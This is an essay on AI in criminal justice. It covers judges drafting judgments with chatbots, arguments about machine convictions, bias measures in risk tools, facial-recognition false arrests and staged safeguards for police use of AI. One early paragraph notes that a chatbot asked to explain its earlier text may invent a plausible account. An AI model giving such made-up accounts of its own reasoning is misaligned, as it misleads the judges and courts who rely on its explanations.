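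The Argentine judge formally kept the decision for himself, since he presided over the trial and signed the judgment. He may have already been sure of the verdict and used the chatbot only to improve the wording, or the chatbot may have supplied the reasons. The judgment could look the same in either case. If he had deleted one line, probably nobody would have asked about the chatbot. Judge Wingate's withdrawn ruling in the United States raised a similar problem, but there the errors revealed how it had been drafted.

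Using a language model to draft judgments poses a serious problem for the reasoned evaluation of evidence. Written reasons let a higher court check the decision, and writing them also shows the judge where the evidence does not add up. A judge who intends to convict may discover while writing that she can't explain how the defendant got from the bakery to the petrol station in twenty minutes. A language model can produce a fluent justification for either verdict almost at once, so she may never notice the gap. The higher court then reviews an argument that played no part in her decision to convict.

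An AI draft is only partly comparable to the drafts by human assistants that judges have long signed. A judge who signs a draft unread has no more control if a clerk wrote it than if a chatbot did. But a clerk who has sat through the trial may tell the judge that the draft doesn't work. The judge can also ask the clerk later about the reasons for a particular paragraph, whereas a chatbot asked to explain its earlier text may make up a plausible account.

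A decision should count as reserved to the judge only if she could have reached a different one and saw the facts that might have led her to it. Her signature does not establish either condition. Before opening a draft, a judge could write down her verdict and the two or three facts that convinced her, and the court could keep that note with her instructions to the program. If she used a summary of the testimony, she would have to check the original on every point the parties dispute. Lawyers on both sides could help by marking those points. These steps would use some of the time the program saves, but a court that cannot spare that time cannot say that the judge made the decision.

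### The argument that only a human may convict

Some people think that a machine should never convict anyone, even if it were better at it. In a report to the United Nations (2025), Margaret Satterthwaite, the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the right to a tribunal requires access to a human judge. The people who wrote the human rights treaties had no reason to consider any other kind of judge, so the wording alone can't settle the question. The moral argument runs roughly as follows:

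1. A conviction blames the defendant in public, besides establishing what he did.
2. Only a moral agent, someone who grasps moral reasons and is bound by them, can blame another person.
3. The defendant's dignity entitles him to be heard by someone who can understand what he says and what the punishment would mean to him.
4. Whoever condemns him must be able to answer for it with reasons of their own.
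5. Current AI systems are not moral agents, do not understand punishment in that sense and cannot answer for a verdict.
6. Therefore only a human may convict.

The first premise is hard to deny, because without blame, prison would be a kind of quarantine. The premise is weaker for minor offences, since a parking fine hardly condemns anyone. The argument therefore does not rule out automating minor penalties.

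One objection to the second premise is that the state does the blaming and the judge merely announces it. German judgments, for example, open with the words "in the name of the people". The best reply is that a state can only blame through people who accept its reasons and could have refused to apply them, though tired magistrates may not always meet that condition.

Dignity can also be a reason to use a machine, since Keller might reasonably feel that a court would respect him most by getting the answer right. The court could let him choose between a human and a machine, as many defendants can choose between a jury and a judge. But such choices are rarely free. If a human trial meant eight more months in custody and a machine trial could be held tomorrow, he might accept the machine to avoid the wait, which is also why innocent people sometimes plead guilty.

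The fourth premise may also count against juries, because they give no reasons and nobody disciplines jurors for a mistaken verdict. Anyone who accepts jury trials must either drop the premise or say that the court as a whole answers for the verdict. The premise is a stronger argument for written judgments than for human judges. The fifth premise describes today's systems, and philosophers disagree about whether a future system could be a moral agent.

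If the argument succeeds, it rules out both machine judges and human judges who convict because a program recommended it. A judge who convicts Keller for that reason has not blamed him for anything she has found him to have done. She has passed on the program's result, and her signature does not meet any of the argument's requirements.

### The case for giving machines more authority

The opposing case begins with the inconsistency of human judges. In 1974, researchers gave 50 US federal judges the same set of case files. The sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. His punishment would have depended more on which judge he got than on anything about him, so tracking can fail even when no software is involved.

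Algorithms may also predict better than judges. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm deciding bail cases in New York City could have reduced missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without more missed dates. They could not observe whether detained defendants would have missed court, so they relied partly on comparisons between strict and lenient judges. Their estimate also assumes that the algorithm decides alone. Field trials of scores that judges may override have shown much smaller effects.

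More recent experiments have compared language models with judges on legal reasoning. In one reported in 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent supported. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. In 2026 they repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a civil dispute about which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 judges did so about half the time.

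If human judges convicted 100 innocent people in every 10,000 trials and a machine would convict 40, requiring human judges would mean convicting 60 more innocent people. Anyone who defends the right to a human judge would have to justify it to those 60 people.

One answer is that nobody knows the real figures. Researchers can see whether a released defendant comes to court, but they seldom learn for certain whether a convicted one was guilty. Both experiments with language models also gave the facts on paper, so they did not test the hardest part of most criminal trials, which is deciding whom to believe. Ignoring sympathy is right only for some decisions. Sympathy should not affect the finding on whether Keller robbed the petrol station, but if he did it to pay for his daughter's medicine, the sentencing judge ought to take that into account. A designer could tell the model to consider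 such facts, but somebody would then have to decide how much they count.

Whether machines are less biased also depends on how bias is measured. In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. A tool can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure and very unequal by another. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 600 people in A and 200 in B, and in each group 60% of those flagged reoffend. Among the people who do not reoffend, the tool has wrongly flagged 240 of 500 in A (48%) and 80 of 800 in B (10%).

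| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 600 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| People who would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 240 (48%) | 80 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is almost five times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no realistic tool can equalize both measures. Which one to equalize is a question of justice that no one can answer with statistics.

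Defenders of machines reasonably reply that human judges face the same conflict, and that nobody can see how they resolve it. Anyone with access to a model can run Keller's file a thousand times with a different name, age or address and count how often the answer changes. Nobody can test a judge this way, because she will remember the file the second time. In this respect, it is easier to test whether a machine responds to the right reasons than whether a person does. But if every court uses the same flawed model, its faults affect every defendant in the country, not only those who come before one prejudiced judge.

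The case for requiring a human is strongest for verdict and sentence, because blame is central to both. A detention order is not supposed to blame anyone, so the case for a human judge there depends on the facts the tool lacks and on who sets the acceptable level of risk. If a tool had those facts and the law openly set that level, it would be difficult to object to letting the tool order a defendant's release, but not detention.

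Something similar is possible for verdicts, because the argument that only a human may convict does not rule out letting a machine prevent a conviction. A court could convict only when a judge and a machine, working separately, both found guilt. In the invented figures, this would reduce the number of innocent people convicted from 100 to at most 40, since both would have to be wrong about the same person. A human would still have found every convicted person guilty. However, more guilty people would go free, and in Italy a binding veto would breach Article 15, which also reserves acquittals to the magistrate. A court could instead have a second judge hear the case when the first judge and the machine disagreed, as long as the first judge had written down her verdict before seeing the machine's.

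## Whether control at trial can make up for weak control earlier

Careful procedures for reaching a verdict protect only the people whose cases get that far. Ubertis accepts this limit because he thinks it would be unreasonable to impose his five conditions on preliminary investigations, the stage at which Italian police and prosecutors gather evidence before deciding whether to charge. He would let a machine suggest explanations for a suspect's behaviour, places to look for traces of the crime or possible causes of a death at that stage. He would still bar investigators from using a tool in a way that conflicts with fundamental rights, and courts from using any output at trial that fails the five conditions.

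He leaves most of the argument unstated, but it probably runs like this:

1. In an investigation, an AI output is only a lead, and a lead proves nothing.
2. If the output matters to the result, the trial will test it.
3. If it fails the test, the court will exclude it, and its influence will end there.
4. The conditions can therefore wait until the trial.

This works well for some of Ubertis's examples. If a program suggests that a man found at the foot of a staircase was poisoned, the pathologist looks for poison, and it hardly matters whether anyone knows the program's error rate. But he also lists programs that assess how credible a person is from factors such as the light, the person's age and their distance from the event. A detective who learns that the neighbour's account is "credible" has something closer to a conclusion than a hypothesis, and may arrest Keller that evening.

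### Harm before the trial

The police can arrest someone on a lead that doesn't prove guilt. After a facial recognition match, Angela Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before she reached North Dakota, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. She says nobody interviewed her in that time. Biometric Update reports that, according to her complaint, she had lost her home, car and belongings by the time she got out. Prosecutors dismissed the charges before trial, so no trial judge had the chance to exclude the match, and excluding it would not have given her back her home.

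People who do get a trial may wait a long time for it. In the last three months of 2025, the median wait in England and Wales for defendants who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury was 48.9 weeks from the day their case reached the Crown Court (*Criminal court statistics quarterly*, 2026). Many of them were on bail, but if meaningful control begins only at trial, such defendants typically wait almost a year for it.

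Under European human rights law, a fair trial does not make up for a bad arrest. The European Convention protects liberty in a separate article, which requires reasonable suspicion for an arrest like Keller's and entitles people to compensation if the police breach it. But the European Court judges the fairness of a trial as a whole, so a later safeguard can sometimes make up for an earlier defect. Lasagni and Contissa doubt that a later safeguard can make up for a court's reliance on group statistics instead of the defendant's own circumstances, because individual assessment is so basic to a fair hearing. They were writing about risk scores, so their point applies to arrests only by analogy.

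Ubertis could reply that his first limit already deals with this, since liberty is a fundamental right. Read broadly, that limit would forbid any arrest based on an unchecked match, and his exemption would cover little more than hypotheses. But his example is a personality profile that violates the right not to incriminate oneself, so he seems to have been thinking of forbidden kinds of tool rather than how much checking an ordinary tool needs before an arrest.

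His position on custody is also unclear. Italian judges can order custody during the preliminary investigation, which is exempt from the conditions, yet he wants the conditions to govern courts' use of machines. The better reading is that the conditions apply to custody orders, since these can deprive someone of freedom for months and a judge is already involved.

### Cases that never reach a trial

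The second premise fails most often, because trials are rare. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, 97.7% of 66,662 federal cases in the 2025 fiscal year ended in guilty pleas. Even in murder cases, about three in four did. These figures cover only people sentenced in federal court, and most American criminal cases are in state courts.

In England and Wales, 61% of Crown Court defendants who entered a plea in the last quarter of 2025 pleaded guilty to all charges. In the magistrates' courts, 74% of people accused of more serious offences pleaded guilty in 2024, according to the Sentencing Academy's *Guilty Pleas*. *Criminal court statistics quarterly* reports that jury trials after a not guilty plea made up only 3% of the trial cases completed in the two levels of court. Magistrates also hold contested trials, so the share of cases tested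 at trial is higher than 3%. But in the last quarter of 2025, they also dealt with almost 216,000 defendants under the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate decides a minor case on the papers.

Other cases never reach a court. The police and prosecutors settled 226,300 of them by out-of-court resolutions in 2025, according to *Criminal Justice Statistics quarterly* (2026). Most were community resolutions, in which the offender might apologise or pay for the damage. An officer who offers one based on a face match may be the last official to look at that match.

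The Italian figures are old, but in 2004 plea agreements and abbreviated trials ended 16.2% of prosecutions in the ordinary criminal courts. All special procedures together accounted for 32.7%, though some of them still lead to a full trial. The abbreviated trial is awkward for Ubertis's argument even if it is less common than guilty pleas are in the United States. The defendant agrees to let the judge decide the case from the investigation file and normally gets a third off the sentence if convicted. Material that was exempt from the five conditions while the police were gathering it then becomes the basis of the verdict. Unless Ubertis's bar on using failed outputs at trial covers this procedure, an output could start as a lead and be used as proof without ever meeting those conditions.

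An untested output can also help to produce a guilty plea. Suppose the prosecutor offers Keller two years, and he would get ten if a court convicted him after a trial. If he cares only about his expected time in prison, he should accept when

chance of conviction > sentence offered ÷ sentence after trial

which here means a chance above 20%. He knows that he is innocent and puts the risk at 10%, so he refuses. Then his lawyer tells him that a computer has matched his face with a score of 93%. He now puts the risk at 30% and pleads guilty, and nobody ever asks what the 93% meant.

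A defender of the exemption can answer that trials influence cases that never reach them. A prosecutor who expects a court to exclude a match will look for better evidence, and a defence lawyer can threaten to contest it. Robert Dillon benefited from something like this. Reason reports that he posted bail and pleaded not guilty, and that his lawyer's evidence ended the case. But the threat works only if the defence knows about the match and the client is able to wait. It is weakest in petty cases, because hardly anyone hires an expert to fight a trespassing charge. Yet according to Biometric Update, Officer Jager in Reno says he has arrested people on a casino's face matches up to hundreds of times.

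### What exclusion leaves in place

Suppose instead that Keller is guilty. The police search his flat because of an unchecked match and find the petrol station's cash bag under the bed. At trial the prosecutor offers the bag as evidence and never mentions the match. Ubertis's bar has no effect, because the match is not in evidence.

Countries differ on whether the court may use the bag as evidence. American courts generally exclude evidence that the police find through an unlawful search, with several exceptions. Italian courts have usually let prosecutors use objects connected with a crime even if the search was unlawful. If the police had a valid warrant, the question may not arise in either country.

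The defender is right that the bag proves just as much however the police found it, and that is a good reason not to exclude it merely because an AI tool suggested the address. But a trial court sees only the searches that succeeded. If the police search 100 homes on unchecked matches and find evidence in 30, judges will see the 30 cases in which the tool was right but not the other 70 households, so the tool will look far more accurate at trial than it is.

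Hiding the origin of evidence can also make it look stronger. In the invented line-ups described earlier, choosing the suspects by face search raised the share of innocent people among those identified from 3% to 16%. A jury that hears about the line-up but not the face search will probably assume something like the lower figure.

American lawyers call it "parallel construction" when investigators build a second, presentable route to their evidence to keep the first out of court. Nobody knows how often investigators do this with AI. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about using it, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

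An early suspicion can influence later evidence even if everyone is honest. In 2011 the psychologist Itiel Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian published a test using mixed DNA from an American gang rape case. The original analysts, who knew that another suspect had made a deal and was testifying against the defendant, concluded that they could not exclude the defendant as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded him, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

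This was a single case, and the 17 worked in a different laboratory, so local practice may explain part of the difference. Still, it is a serious problem for the third premise. If the analyst who examined the swab from the counter knew that a face search had picked Keller, the match may have affected her reading of the DNA. A judge who excludes the match does not remove that effect, and will probably treat the DNA result as independent evidence. Withholding the match from the analyst would prevent this, but someone has to do that during the investigation.

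### Urgency, cheap leads and warrants

The best arguments for relying on control at trial are practical. Detectives looking for an abducted child, for example, should not have to wait for peer review before they use a face search. But three of the five conditions (peer review, a known error rate and an explanation that lawyers can understand) concern the tool itself, so a police force can meet them before it buys the software. Only the other two cannot be met in an emergency, because the suspect's lawyer cannot challenge the data that night and there is no trial evidence yet for a judge to weigh.

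Secrecy is a stronger reason than speed for postponing the defence's challenge, because a suspect who hears about the search may destroy evidence. This justifies a delay, but less so after his arrest, when he already knows that the police suspect him.

The known false arrests were seldom urgent. Nine months passed between the restaurant incident and Dillon's arrest, and about five months between the bad cheque in Kentucky and Alain Osorio's arrest, so the police had time to telephone an employer.

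The next argument is that a discarded lead does almost no harm, and the Lipps case partly supports it. According to her lawsuit, police in West Fargo reviewed the same match as police in neighbouring Fargo and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If Fargo had done the same, Lipps would never have heard of the match. Instead, Fargo acted on it, and she spent more than five months in jail. The harm depended on what the police did with the match, which is a reason to attach the conditions to the act rather than to the stage of the case.

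Warrants let a judge check the police before any trial, but Lipps, Dillon and Osorio were all arrested on warrants. Lipps alleges that Fargo's police presented the match as a positive identification and did not disclose that nobody had verified it.

According to ID Tech, Judge Meredith denied the detective in Osorio's Kentucky case immunity from the lawsuit at this stage. The ruling may make detectives more candid, but it came 22 months after the arrest. A warrant would be a better check if every application had to include the original image, the other candidates and any facts that pointed away from the suspect.

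### When everyone checks the last signature

Suppose nobody in Keller's case did anything obviously wrong. An analyst runs the face search and checks that the result is plausible. Officer Brandt checks that the analyst has reported a match, and her sergeant checks that Brandt has attached the report. A magistrate sees the sergeant's approval and issues a warrant. The prosecutor sees the warrant and charges Keller, who is in custody. Keller accepts a plea deal, and the judge checks that he is pleading guilty voluntarily. None of the six people who reviewed the case has opened the note about his shift at the bakery.

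If the first five people each examined the match and the file afresh, and each independently caught half of the errors, only about 3 in 100 false matches would get past all five. If only the analyst examined the match, catching errors at the same rate, 50 would get through, and the file would still contain the same five approvals.

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The analyst understands the software and the magistrate knows that she must answer for the warrant, but there is a responsibility gap unless one person does both. Ubertis's conditions never apply because there is no trial.

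One alternative is to impose equal conditions at every stage. Applied literally, this would protect nobody and would stop Brandt from phoning the bakery until Keller's lawyer had argued about the database. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, a policy paper from Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for suspects' rights, proposes a more workable version. The authorities would have to tell defendants whenever AI may have influenced a decision about them, from investigation to sentence. Decision-makers would have to give full individual reasons for every such decision, and defendants would get the information and experts they need to contest it.

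These duties would also cover decisions that rest largely, but not solely, on a machine. Fair Trials rightly identifies a gap in EU data protection law for such decisions. In the chain of signatures, Brandt would have had to explain in writing why she thought Keller was the robber, and that might have led her to read the file. But if officers must write full reasons for small decisions as well as large ones, many will paste in the same paragraph each time.

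A second alternative is to make the conditions stricter as the harm increases. In this possible version, each row adds conditions to those in the row above it.

| What the police or court want to do | What they need first |
|---|---|
| Look Keller up or telephone his employer | A tool that somebody independent has tested |
| Search his flat | A fact that does not depend on his face, and a judge who knows about the match and its weaknesses |
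| Arrest him | A check of the original image and the whole file by the person who decides |
| Keep him in custody | A hearing at which his lawyer can contest the match |

Lasagni and Contissa give some support for a scale like this, since they consider forecasts about places less of a threat to fundamental rights than tools aimed at individuals. The scale would probably have prevented the arrest in the chain of signatures, because Brandt would have had to read the file herself. A rule requiring only "corroboration" would not have prevented it, since each official could have treated the previous one's approval as corroboration.

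A weakness of the scale is that it overlooks how small harms add up. Lasagni and Contissa note that a forecast about a street can lead to more police stops of the people who live there. Each stop may be brief, but a resident stopped thirty times a year has suffered more than someone questioned once at home. The scale would therefore have to count repeated acts as well as serious ones.

The third alternative is a record kept from the output's first use to the judgment. It would contain the original image, the candidates and their scores, who opened which documents, and what each official decided. By itself it would not have prevented Keller's arrest, because an official who doesn't read the file won't read the record either. But it would show that nobody had opened the note. If the prosecutor had to hand over the record before any plea, Keller's lawyer could find the alibi before Keller was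 convicted.

Only the record helps when the origin of evidence is hidden, because it would show a court what led the police to the cash bag. If the force also kept records of the 70 searches that found nothing, a judge could see how often the tool was wrong. The software should create the entries automatically, because some officers avoid making notes about AI.

A sliding scale and a record work best together. The scale can prevent a bad arrest, and the record lets somebody outside the police find out whether officers followed the scale. With both in place, Ubertis's exemption could still cover hypotheses and telephone calls, but it would end at the first search or arrest. Judges who take guilty pleas already ask defendants whether they understand what they are giving up. They could also ask whether the defence has seen the record, and refuse the plea until the defence has seen it.
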